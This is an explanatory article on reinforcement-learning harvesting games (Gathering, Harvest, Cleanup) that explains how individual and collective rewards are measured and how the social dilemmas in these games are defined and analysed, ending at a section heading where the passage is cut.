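# Total and individual reward as measures of cooperation and conflict in multi-agent harvesting games

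## What are resource-harvesting games, and how is reward counted in them?

Resource-harvesting games are simulated worlds in which several agents collect rewards from a shared stock. In some, the agents can harvest so fast that they destroy the stock. In others, the stock runs out unless some agent gives up harvesting time to maintain it. Machine-learning researchers use these games to study cooperation and conflict between learning programs. The games are also crude models of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, where the problem originated.

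Researchers usually measure a group's performance by its collective return, the sum of all its agents' rewards. In most experiments, each agent learns from its own rewards and the total changes only as a side effect, so researchers look at the total and the individual rewards together.

### Agents, observations and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) starts from the case of a single agent. At each time step the world is in some state, which in a grid game means the position of every player and every apple. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives a number called its reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. The grid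 games below run in episodes of a fixed number of steps, typically 1,000, and reset after each episode.

An agent seldom sees the whole state, a limit called partial observation. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of the game Harvest in which each agent sees a window that reaches 20 squares ahead of it and about ten to either side. An agent that strips the trees in front of it may therefore not know whether the far end of the map is full or bare. Each agent has eight actions: four steps, two rotations, firing a beam and standing still.

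Several agents in one world make a Markov game, which consists of:

- a set of $N$ agents and a set of states;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state $s$ and the actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$ that the agents take together;
- a reward function $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ for each agent $i$.

If agents see only part of the state, the list also includes an observation function. The reward functions matter most here. Each agent has its own, but its value depends on everyone's actions, so one agent's harvest can lower what another will earn.

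Du and colleagues sort multi-agent games by how the agents' reward functions relate. In a fully cooperative game, all agents have the same reward function. In a purely competitive game, the rewards always sum to zero. Harvesting games are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents have separate rewards and can gain from working together but also from getting in each other's way. Comparing total reward with individual rewards is worthwhile only in mixed-motive games, because the total is always zero in a zero-sum game, and in a fully cooperative game every agent's reward already rises and falls with the group's.

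In the early experiments each agent learned independently and treated the others as part of the scenery. The scenery keeps changing, though, because the others are learning too. (More recent experiments also use language models as agents. The model reads a description of what its character can see and replies with an action.)

### Step reward, discounted value and return

People use "reward" loosely for three different quantities. The reward proper, $r_{i,t}$, is what agent $i$ receives at step $t$: usually 1 if it has just picked up an apple and 0 if not. The discounted value is what the agent learns to maximise:

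$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_{i,t}\right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over chance, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The individual return is what experimenters report. It is the plain sum over an episode of $T$ steps, without any discount:

$$R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t}$$

The difference between $V_i$ and $R_i$ can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Perolat and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 by default, so an apple 100 steps away counts as 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away counts as less than 0.01. In an invented example, one agent eats an apple at every step for 50 steps and then finds nothing more, while another eats one apple every five steps for 1,000 steps. Their returns are 50 and 200, but their discounted values, counted from the first step, are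 about 39.5 and 20.4. An agent can therefore do well by the quantity it learns from and badly by the one in the published graph, even with no other agents present.

The reward used to train agents can also differ from the reward that is counted, because researchers sometimes alter the training signal. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave some agents an internal penalty for receiving more or less reward than the others. The individual return excludes such penalties and counts only what the game itself gives or takes away.

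### Gathering, Harvest and Cleanup

Gathering is the simplest of the three games. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two players on a grid with apples. A player gets a reward of 1 for picking up an apple, which then disappears and comes back after a fixed number of frames. Players can also fire a beam in a straight line. Two hits tag the other player, removing it from the game for a set time while the shooter has the apples to itself. Neither player gets any direct reward from tagging.

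The experimenters can vary how long an apple takes to return and how long a tagged player stays out of the game. Each apple returns on its own timer, so eating apples doesn't reduce future growth. Cooperation in Gathering therefore means not tagging the other player, and Leibo and colleagues classify policies by how often they use the beam.

Harvest makes growth depend on what the agents leave behind. Perolat and colleagues, who called it simply the commons game, ran it with up to twelve agents. An apple pays 1 here too. After someone eats it, the empty position has a certain chance of growing a new apple at each step, and that chance depends on $L$, the number of apples within a radius of two squares:

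- with more than four apples nearby, 0.1 per step, so an average wait of 10 steps;
- with three or four, 0.05, an average wait of 20 steps;
- with one or two, 0.01, an average wait of 100 steps;
- with none, 0.

Once a player eats the last apple in a patch, no position there has a neighbouring apple, so the chance of regrowth is zero. Holding back later can't restore the patch, which stays empty until the episode ends and the map resets. Regrowth slows even before the patch is empty, and a patch with two apples left regrows at a tenth of the speed of a dense one. A completely full patch also produces nothing, because it has no empty positions to fill. The best yield comes from harvesting steadily while leaving enough apples for regrowth.

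In the Harvest map that Hughes and colleagues use, thin links of apples join the denser regions. Hughes and colleagues describe a sustainable policy as one that harvests from the dense regions and leaves the apples that connect the patches. The large open map from 2017 was designed to make sustainable harvesting a group problem, since one agent cannot eat all the apples on it but several together easily can.

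Cleanup, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018 for groups of five, puts the work and the reward in different places. Apples grow in a field and give a reward of 1 each, but their growth depends on a river elsewhere on the map. At each step, new waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40 per cent of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and none grow once the river is saturated. Each episode starts with the river past that point, so no apples grow until a player goes to the river and clears waste with a cleaning beam.

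Cleaning pays nothing. An agent at the river is also not in the field, as *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) points out, so it loses apples while it works. If nobody cleans, everyone's return is zero. If others clean, an agent does better by staying among the apples. (The supplement to the 2018 paper has a slip that anyone rebuilding the game will run into. It gives the chance of a new apple as $0.125x$, where $x$ is the saturation of the river, which would make apples thrive on waste. The main text has growth falling as waste builds up, so 0.125 is presumably the ceiling for a clean river.)

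### Common pool and public good

Harvest is a common-pool problem, in which players draw on a shared stock. In *Dynamics of Rules and Resources*, Cardenas, Janssen and Bousquet describe a common-pool resource as rival, meaning that what one person takes is unavailable to others, and non-excludable, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone out. Players cooperate in Harvest by limiting how much they take.

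Cleanup is a public-good problem. A public good is a benefit shared by all that exists only if some agents give something up to provide it, and here the good is the clean river. The apples are still rival, since two agents cannot eat the same one, but the main problem is who will clean the river so that apples can grow. Cooperating therefore requires action. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) likewise distinguishes Cleanup, which it calls a game of provision, from a game of symmetric restraint, in which every agent faces the same temptation.

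Gathering only partly fits the common-pool description. Both players can take the apples, and each one eaten is gone for a while. They can fight over the apples, but they cannot permanently deplete the supply.

### The time-out beam and the fining beam

All three games let agents act against each other, and the details affect how to read the scores. In the 2017 Harvest, the time-out beam removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. The hit itself doesn't change anyone's reward, but the target can't eat while it is removed, and the shooter misses whatever it could have eaten while chasing and aiming. So in this version, as in Gathering, an individual return is exactly the number of apples that agent ate, and the collective return is the number the group ate.

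Hughes and colleagues gave the agents in both Cleanup and Harvest a fining beam instead. A hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, while a miss subtracts nothing. The target is not removed from the game. Each successful fine lowers the collective return by 51, which cancels the reward from 51 apples. A group can therefore eat plenty of apples and still have a low total, so readers need to know the number of apples eaten to interpret it.

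### From the laboratory commons to today's suites

Researchers studied the problem behind these games before the software existed. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in "The Tragedy of the Commons" that users of a shared resource would inevitably overharvest it unless an outside authority imposed rules on them. Field research by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and others challenged this. They documented some communities that had worked out their own rules for fisheries, forests and water, and others that had failed to.

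In the first laboratory experiments, which began in the late 1980s, each participant decided only how much to take in each round. Later experiments added space and time. In *TURFs in the Lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2007) and *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues), participants harvested a renewable resource in real time on a computer screen.

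The version closest to Harvest came three years after the *TURFs* paper. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which five people shared a grid of 29 by 29 cells with 210 tokens on it. Participants moved their figures with the arrow keys and earned 2 cents per token. Tokens grew back faster where more of them remained. A group that collected everything at once would end a four-minute period with little more than the original 210 tokens, while a group that paced itself could reach about 665. The best plan was to keep half the cells filled for most of the period and clear them just before the end, because leftover tokens earned nothing. Likewise, an apple still on the tree at the last step of Harvest adds nothing to anyone's return. In some periods, participants could also pay one token to remove two from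 another participant.

In 2017, Perolat and colleagues adapted this design, replacing the human players with learning agents. They also replaced the fine with the time-out beam because they thought a penalty should affect play, not just the scores. A year later, Hughes and colleagues brought back the fine at a much harsher exchange rate and added the game Cleanup.

Both games are now available in shared software collections. An open-source version of both appeared in 2019. Melting Pot, released in 2021 with a second edition in 2022, includes Clean Up and Commons Harvest among its many multi-agent games. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine such environments to run on graphics processors, and they report training at least 50 times faster than on Melting Pot. JaxMARL, a more general library, includes two small games of the same family.

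For language-model agents, GovSim provides a shared resource to manage as a society, and Concordia provides a tool for simulating social interaction. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the newest suite, released in October 2026, which keeps the two basic dilemmas but hides some of the rules. The agents have five trials on the same map to find out by experiment, for instance, which pair of tools clears which kind of waste, or which colour and ripeness of apple gives the most reward.

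With so many versions about, the name of a game does not settle its rules. The chance of regrowth in Harvest is a good example:

| Apples within two squares | Perolat and colleagues | Hughes and colleagues | Guo, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

In all three, apples never grow back in a patch that has been stripped. But an empty position with one neighbouring apple takes 100 steps on average to regrow its own under the 2017 rules and 1,000 under the SocialJax rules, so an agent that leaves one apple preserves much less in SocialJax than in the original. *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses a version of Harvest in which apples also cannot regrow on a square where an agent is standing.

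The beams vary just as much. In *$\alpha$-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit only sends the target to a random starting point, where it can immediately resume eating. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version of Cleanup in which the penalty beam fines the target 50 and removes it for 25 steps, and cleaning subtracts 1 from the cleaner's reward. A cleaner's return in this version can therefore fall below zero even if nobody fines it, whereas in the 2018 game a cleaner that neither fines others nor is fined earns at least zero. Two collective returns from "Cleanup" are comparable only if the rules, number of agents and episode length match.

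## Why does adding up all agents' rewards measure the welfare of the group?

The collective return is the sum of the individual returns of all $N$ agents in an episode:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

Du and colleagues found little agreement among researchers on how to measure cooperation in mixed-motive games, but all the methods they reviewed treated the total of all agents' rewards, or the average per agent, as important. The total matters because an agent's actions change other agents' rewards as well as its own, and only the total includes both effects. Perolat and colleagues point out that one agent's return is a poor guide to how well the group is doing. An agent in Harvest may have a high return because the trees are full of apples, or because it has just stripped them.

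### An act's effect on the actor and on everyone else

Suppose agent $i$ does something different while the other agents keep their policies. The total changes by

$$\Delta U = \Delta R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta R_j$$

When an agent changes its behavior, the change in total reward is the change in its own return plus the externality, which is the sum of the changes in everyone else's returns. Suppose an agent in Cleanup spends 50 steps at the river and so eats 10 fewer apples, while its four companions eat 40 more between them. Its own return falls by 10, the externality is +40, and the total rises by 30. Any one agent's return would show only the cleaner's loss or a companion's gain, whereas the total includes both.

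The externality is always measured against what the agent would otherwise have done, and it also depends on how the others respond. For example, if a second cleaner leaves the river once the first arrives, the companions gain less than 40.

Perolat and colleagues estimated externalities in Harvest by mixing taggers, whose trained policies used the time-out beam, with non-taggers, whose policies didn't, in a group of twelve. After 500 episodes of training, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the average return of both the remaining taggers and the other non-taggers, which they call a uniform externality. After 3,000 episodes, in groups with more than five non-taggers, the same replacement raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the non-taggers, which makes the externality contingent. These gains and losses partly cancel in the sum, so the externality can be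 near zero even when the effects on individual agents are large.

### Transfers and Pareto efficiency

If two agents are walking towards the same apple, the total rises by 1 whichever of them eats it. A pure transfer takes reward from one agent and gives the same amount to another, so $\Delta R_i$ and the externality cancel and the total stays the same. Some of the methods that Du and colleagues review let agents give rewards to each other in this way. If the total rises after researchers introduce these gifts, the agents must be harvesting or cleaning differently, because the gifts themselves can't change it. Fines in the games of Hughes and colleagues directly lower the total, because the agent that imposes the fine and the agent that is fined both lose reward that nobody receives.

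An outcome with the highest attainable total also meets a weaker standard that economists use, called Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no attainable alternative makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. No such alternative can exist when the total is at its maximum, because the alternative's total would be higher.

A Pareto-efficient outcome doesn't always have the highest total return. Suppose two agents can reach only two outcomes, returns of 50 each or returns of 95 and 0. The unequal outcome has the lower total, but it is still Pareto efficient because switching to the equal one would lower the first agent's return by 45.

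A higher total does not mean that every agent has gained. If returns go from 50 each to 120 and 10, the total rises by 30 while one agent loses 40. If the winner gave the other agent 45, the total would stay the same and both would be better off than before, at 75 and 55, but most of these games have no action for transferring reward.

### What the sum assumes

In economics, a social welfare function is a rule that combines the welfare of individuals into one number for society. The utilitarian rule is to add up individual welfare, which is why Perolat and colleagues call $U$ the utilitarian metric. The philosopher Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the early utilitarians hardly defended this choice. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over all the people it affects, but he gave no argument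 for adding them rather than combining them in some other way.

Adding up agents' rewards requires measuring them in a common unit. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that utilitarians must be able to compare utility differences across people but need not compare utility levels. Suppose two outcomes give a pair of agents returns of (10, 10) and (16, 6). The totals are 20 and 22, so the second outcome ranks higher. Adding 100 to the second agent's return in both outcomes makes the totals 120 and 122, which doesn't change the ranking. Doubling that agent's rewards instead makes the totals 30 and 28, which reverses it.

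The sum also gives every agent equal weight. This is mathematically hard to separate from the choice of unit, because doubling an agent's weight has the same effect on the total as doubling its rewards.

The sum of all agents' rewards ignores how they are distributed. Ten agents with 10 apples each have the same total as one agent with 100 and nine with none, and an agent's hundredth apple counts as much as another agent's first. Other welfare functions treat these cases differently, and researchers usually report a measure of equality alongside the total.

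### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding comes from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and starts from choices between gambles. If a person's preferences among gambles are consistent enough, we can assign a number to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average. These numbers are called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the consistency conditions are the axioms of expected utility theory. The discounted value $V_i$ of a learning agent is also an average over random outcomes.

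For a fixed population, Greaves states the premises of the theorem as follows:

- the ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory;
- for each individual, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that individual satisfies the axioms too;
- if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

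The last premise is a Pareto condition applied to gambles. Together, the premises imply that a sum of the individuals' expected utilities can represent the overall ranking, if we choose a suitable scale for each person's utility.

A small example shows where the addition comes from. Write an outcome for two people as a pair of utilities, and let $W$ be its overall value. One coin toss leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and another leads to (1, 1) or (0, 0). Each person has an average of 0.5 under both tosses, so the tosses are equally good for each of them and, by the Pareto condition, equally good overall. Since the overall value of a toss is also an average,

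$$\tfrac{1}{2}W(1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,1) = \tfrac{1}{2}W(1,1) + \tfrac{1}{2}W(0,0)$$

If we set $W(0,0)$ to zero, then $W(1,1) = W(1,0) + W(0,1)$. The value of both people having a unit is the sum of the values of each having one alone.

Someone who values equality for its own sake will object to this step. The toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) always leaves one person with nothing, while the other toss always gives both people the same amount. Greaves notes that this difference is a principled reason to reject a Pareto condition on gambles.

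The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection: von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how someone ranks gambles, and need not measure how well off that person is. Greaves defends Harsanyi on this point. She argues that "well-being" had no exact numerical scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one, and that the dispute is mostly about the meaning of a word.

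She accepts, though, that the theorem doesn't establish equal weights. Each person's utilities come from that person's own ranking and have no unit in common with anyone else's. So even if they do measure well-being, the theorem only gives

$$W = \sum_{i} a_i w_i$$

where $w_i$ is person $i$'s well-being and the weights $a_i$ are positive but otherwise unknown. Rescaling everyone's utilities can make the weights disappear from the formula, but they are then hidden in the scales. Getting equal weights takes a further premise, for example that swapping two people's positions makes no difference to the overall value, and that premise makes sense only if their well-being is comparable.

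Economists have long disputed whether utilities can be compared between people. Lionel Robbins argued influentially against such comparisons in 1932, and Harsanyi's 1955 paper begins with objections by economists in the tradition of Vilfredo Pareto to treating welfare as a simple sum. Harsanyi replies that we compare utilities all the time, for instance when we decide which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. He attributes differences between people to their upbringing, experience and genes, and supposes that the same psychological laws link those causes to everyone's utility. He argues that we know these laws poorly and make mistakes, but that this does not make the comparisons meaningless. He concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much other people really enjoy a very esoteric kind of abstract art. Ng reports in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility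 Comparisons* that many economists still reject the comparisons, but defends them using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness.

### Apples and water

Harvest and Cleanup avoid part of this problem because their rules give every apple a score of 1, whoever eats it. All returns are therefore in apples, and their sum is well defined. The sum involves no psychology, and "welfare" here means only success at the task the designers set.

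The agents' behaviour doesn't determine the scale of their rewards. If we double all of one agent's rewards, its ranking of policies stays the same, but the group's total changes. The designers also decide how much apples are worth relative to everything else in the game. Hughes and colleagues, for example, chose a fine that cancels the reward from 50 apples. A smaller fine would raise the total of any group that fines often, even if the agents behaved identically.

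Treating total reward as the group's welfare is harder to defend when the rewards represent something outside the game. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) built a simple model of a water plant with four controllers as agents. Each controls the valve to one sector of society, such as industry or agriculture. The plant starts with 0.5 units of water and gains a constant amount at every step. An open valve lets 0.025 units through per step, and each controller's reward is the amount of water it supplies.

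Every agent's reward is measured in litres, so the total return measures how much water the system delivers. This is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether the plant is running dry. Using the total to measure welfare assumes that a litre does as much good in a factory as on a farm in a drought. Moving ten litres from the farm to the factory leaves the total unchanged, though the farmer could lose a crop. Ranking allocations by welfare would require an estimate of what water is worth to each sector, which reintroduces the weights $a_i$.

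In experiments with paid participants, adding up rewards gives a total amount of money, which may not measure the group's welfare exactly. In the laboratory game from 2010, each token was worth 2 cents to anyone who collected it, but 2 cents may matter more to one student than to another.

### Total, per head and per step

Published papers don't all calculate the total in the same way, and sometimes a paper's words don't match its formula. Perolat and colleagues describe $U$ as the "sum total of all rewards obtained by all agents", and in the next sentence as an average over players. Their formula is neither of these:

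$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i}{T}\right]$$

The formula divides the sum by the number of steps $T$, not by the number of players. The $\mathbb{E}$ again stands for an average over random outcomes. Hughes and colleagues copied the description and the formula a year later and added the name "collective return". Du and colleagues use the sum without dividing it.

Suppose 12 agents collect 3,600 apples in an episode of 1,000 steps, with no fines:

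| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return | sum of all returns | 3,600 |
| Per-capita return | 3,600 / 12 | 300 |
| Collective return per step | 3,600 / 1,000 | 3.6 |
| Per-capita return per step | 3,600 / (12 × 1,000) | 0.3 |

A reader can often work out from the size of the numbers which version a graph shows. An agent in this game eats at most one apple per step, so twelve agents can't earn more than 12 per step between them. If the axis runs into the hundreds, it isn't showing the total per step. (Converting back also requires the right episode length. Perolat and colleagues give 1,000 steps in most places but mention an 1,100-step episode in one, which would turn 3.6 per step into 3,960 apples.)

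If the number of agents and the episode length are fixed, every version of the measure ranks groups in the same order, because each is the total divided by a constant. Du and colleagues describe the average over agents as identical in concept to the sum, which is correct under these conditions.

Groups can rank differently on total reward and per-capita return if group size varies. Ten agents with 10 apples each have a higher total than five agents with 18 each (100 against 90), but a lower per-capita return (10 against 18). Harsanyi says that the sum and the mean of utilities are likewise equivalent only while the number of individuals is constant. His theorem assumes a fixed population, so it can't be used to choose between them. The total is better for measuring how much a group gets from a given map, and the per-capita return is better for measuring how well a typical member does.

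Episode length can also reverse the ranking. In the water model, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the plant runs dry. If the plant gains 0.02 units per step, four controllers that keep their valves open drain it in about six steps and deliver roughly 0.6 units, or 0.1 per step. A group that has one valve open for four steps out of every five delivers 0.02 units per step but can continue for all 1,000 steps, for a total of 20. Dividing by the number of steps played would give the group that emptied the plant a score five times as high as the group that kept it running.

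### Reference points

A total of 3,600 apples could be good or bad, depending on how many the map can produce. In the 2010 laboratory game, totals could range from about 210 to about 665 tokens, so a group total of 438 was about halfway between the worst and best possible results.

Random play is the easiest reference point to measure, since untrained agents already act randomly. In Harvest it is surprisingly hard to beat. Randomly moving agents eat only the apples they happen to walk into, so plenty remain for regrowth. Perolat and colleagues found that the total reward at the start of training was already close to the highest it would reach. At the worst point in training, the agents collected less than half as much. Without the random baseline, a reader might mistake that low figure for the performance of untrained agents.

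Another baseline is a greedy script, which always walks to the nearest apple and eats it. Its score shows what a group gets from competent harvesting without restraint. If trained agents score no better than the script, they may have learned to find apples but not to conserve them. In Cleanup, a script that never cleans earns zero.

The best known policy provides an upper reference point. Researchers can combine it with random play in a normalised score:

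$$\text{score} = \frac{U - U_{\text{random}}}{U_{\text{best}} - U_{\text{random}}}$$

If, for example, random play earned 2,000 apples and the best policy earned 5,000, a group that collected 3,600 would score 0.53. If the best policy earned only 3,700, the same group would score 0.94. The true optimum is rarely known for a large group. Perolat and colleagues show an optimal path for a single agent on a small map, and their trained agent nearly learned it, but planning for twelve agents on a large map is much harder. A score based on the best known policy will therefore fall if someone finds a better one.

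Each of these comparisons needs more than one training run per group. Du and colleagues note that published results vary substantially even for the same algorithm on the same task, so a gap of a few hundred apples between two groups may be due to chance unless it persists over repeated runs.

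## Why can each agent gain from an act that lowers the total?

An agent can gain by overharvesting even when this lowers the group's total reward, because the agent keeps everything it takes but bears only part of the damage.

### Five harvesters

Five agents share an orchard. Each either restrains its harvest, leaving enough apples for regrowth, or strips the trees. The agents that restrain are cooperators and the agents that strip are defectors. If $k$ of the five cooperate, each cooperator earns $4k$ apples and each defector earns $4k + 10$. The collective return is then

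$$U = k \cdot 4k + (5-k)(4k+10) = 50 + 10k$$

| Cooperators ($k$) | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 60 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 70 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 80 |
| 4 | 16 | 26 | 90 |
| 5 | 20 | – | 100 |

Suppose all five agents cooperate, and then one starts stripping. Its return rises from 20 to 26, while each of the other four drops from 20 to 16, so the total changes by 6 − 4 × 4 = −10. These changes are the same in every row of the table. An agent that switches to stripping gains 6, reduces each other agent's return by 4, and lowers the total by 10, however many of the others cooperate.

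The other four therefore have the same reason to switch. If they do so one after another, the total falls from 100 to 50. Each agent gains 6 from its own switch and loses 16 from the other four switches, so it ends with 10 apples, half of what it had at the start. If one agent then goes back to restraining, the total rises only from 50 to 60, and that agent's own return falls from 10 to 4.

### Private gain and shared cost

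The gain of 6 has two parts. Stripping gives the defector 10 extra apples, and it also slows regrowth, which costs every agent 4 apples, the defector included. More generally, suppose defecting gives an agent $g$ extra and lowers the return of each of the $N$ agents, itself included, by $c$. The agent's own return changes by $g - c$ and the total by $g - Nc$. Defecting pays the agent and hurts the group whenever

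$$c < g < Nc$$

which in the example is 4 < 10 < 20. Perolat and colleagues give the left-hand inequality in the language of economics: agents go on harvesting as long as their own share of the cost of taking another unit is smaller than what they gain from it. If a single agent owned the orchard and bore the whole cost of 20, stripping would leave it 10 apples worse off. This fits their experiment with one agent alone on a small map, which learned to harvest sustainably.

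For the same reason, an agent gains little by holding back. Of the 20 apples that a cooperator saves by not stripping, 16 go to other agents. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues put an agent run by the language model Claude Opus 5.5 in a harvesting team with four other models. The agent wrote in its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others."

In a real harvesting game, $g$ and $c$ vary because regrowth depends on how many apples are left. Researchers therefore have to use simulation to estimate the reward from each choice.

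### From thousands of policies to two

The five harvesters have two options each, whereas an agent in Harvest chooses among eight actions a thousand times per episode, and no single action counts as stripping. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of policies. They select policies, label each as cooperating or defecting, and simulate what agents earn when they play these policies against each other. This method, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, treats the choice of a policy as one decision with two options.

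For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues trained some agents where apples were plentiful and tagged players soon returned, and others where apples were scarce and tagged players stayed out for a long time. Agents from the plentiful setting seldom used the beam and became the cooperators, while agents from the scarce setting used it often and became the defectors. They then drew policies from both sets, matched them for an episode, and repeated this until the average return for each pairing settled. These averages form a table with four cells, like those in game theory textbooks.

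A table of this kind becomes unwieldy for larger groups. With twelve agents, it would need $2^{12}$ = 4,096 cells. But if the agents are interchangeable, only the number of cooperators matters, which leaves 13 cases.

### The definition, with fear and greed

Hughes and colleagues used this simplification in 2018 to define a sequential social dilemma for any number of players. It consists of a Markov game and two non-overlapping sets of policies, one labelled cooperating and the other defecting. They write $R_c(\ell)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ for the average returns of cooperators and defectors in a group with $\ell$ cooperators. One of their conditions uses $R_c(0)$, which is undefined because the group has no cooperators.

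Counting only the other agents is easier. Let $C(x)$ be an agent's return if it cooperates while $x$ of the others cooperate, and $D(x)$ its return if it defects. In the 2018 notation, $C(x) = R_c(x+1)$ and $D(x) = R_d(x)$. In the example, $C(x) = 4x + 4$ and $D(x) = 4x + 10$.

| Condition | Meaning | Five harvesters |
|---|---|---|
| $C(N-1) > D(0)$ | All cooperating pays more than all defecting | 20 > 10 |
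| $C(N-1) > C(0)$ | Cooperating pays more if everyone else cooperates than if nobody does | 20 > 4 |
| Fear: $D(0) > C(0)$ | If nobody else cooperates, defecting pays more | 10 > 4 |
| Greed: $D(N-1) > C(N-1)$ | If everyone else cooperates, defecting pays more | 26 > 20 |

A sequential social dilemma must meet the top two conditions in the table and at least one of fear and greed. The example meets all four. Hughes and colleagues state fear for "sufficiently small" numbers of cooperators and greed for "sufficiently large" numbers, and the table uses the two ends of the range. Fear and greed are names for inequalities between returns, so an agent can have either incentive without having emotions.

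Counting the others also avoids the mistake of comparing returns within a single group. The 2018 text compares $R_d(i)$ with $R_c(i)$, the returns of a defector and a cooperator in the same group. An agent deciding whether to switch has to compare two different groups, because its switch changes the number of cooperators. Suppose each defector reduced every agent's return by 12 apples instead of 4, so that in a group with $k$ cooperators, each cooperator earned $12k$ and each defector $12k + 10$. Defectors would still earn 10 more than the cooperators beside them, but a cooperator that switched would lose 2. By the literal comparison, this game has both fear and greed, although no agent gains by defecting.

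The 2018 definition also drops a condition from Leibo and colleagues' two-player version, which required mutual cooperation to give a higher total than one agent exploiting the other. Without this condition, the act that benefits the individual may raise the total. For example, suppose two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 8 and its partner earns nothing. This game meets every condition in the table, but its total is highest, at 8, when one agent defects. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) rules out such cases by requiring the group to do better whenever an agent cooperates instead of defecting. The five harvesters satisfy this requirement because each additional cooperator adds 10 to the total. Cleanup may not, because once the river is clean enough, another cleaner mostly just misses the chance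 to collect apples.

### How to read a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram plots $C(x)$ and $D(x)$ against $x$. It is named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied choices between two options that affect other people in a 1973 paper on hockey helmets, concealed weapons and daylight saving. In the diagram for the five harvesters, the cooperator's line rises from 4 to 20, and the defector's line runs parallel to it from 10 to 26.

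A choice is dominant if it gives an agent more apples whatever the others do, so the line for that choice is above the other line everywhere. Defecting is dominant here because it gives the agent 6 more apples than cooperating at every point.

The diagram also shows the equilibria, the states in which no agent would gain by switching alone. A group with $k$ cooperators is in equilibrium if no cooperator gains by defecting, so $C(k-1) \geq D(k-1)$, and no defector gains by cooperating, so $D(k) \geq C(k)$. At $k = 0$ only the condition on defectors applies, and at $k = N$ only the condition on cooperators. If defecting is dominant, the only equilibrium is $k = 0$. If the lines cross, there may be an equilibrium with both cooperators and defectors, or two equilibria, one at $k = 0$ and one at $k = N$.

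Many diagrams add a line for the average return of the whole group. For the five harvesters this average is $10 + 2k$, which peaks at $k = 5$, while the equilibrium is at $k = 0$. The distance between the peak and the equilibrium represents the conflict between individual and collective interest. In the diagrams of Hughes and colleagues, the average line assumes that the agent in question defects, so it stops at one defector. In the example it would end at 18 apples, and the 20 apples per head under full cooperation would appear only as the last point on the cooperator's line.

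Three classic two-player games show the possible patterns. These are the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues give:

| Game | $C(0)$ | $D(0)$ | $C(1)$ | $D(1)$ | Motive to defect | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Greed | One cooperates, one defects |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Fear | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Both | Both defect |

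*Fairness over Equality* (2026) sorts games by the same two motives and, when agents have unequal payoffs, requires the inequalities to hold for each agent separately. The difference between the motives matters because assurance that a partner will cooperate removes the reason to defect in a Stag Hunt but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent with a cooperating partner earns a reward of 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

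### How researchers estimate the curves

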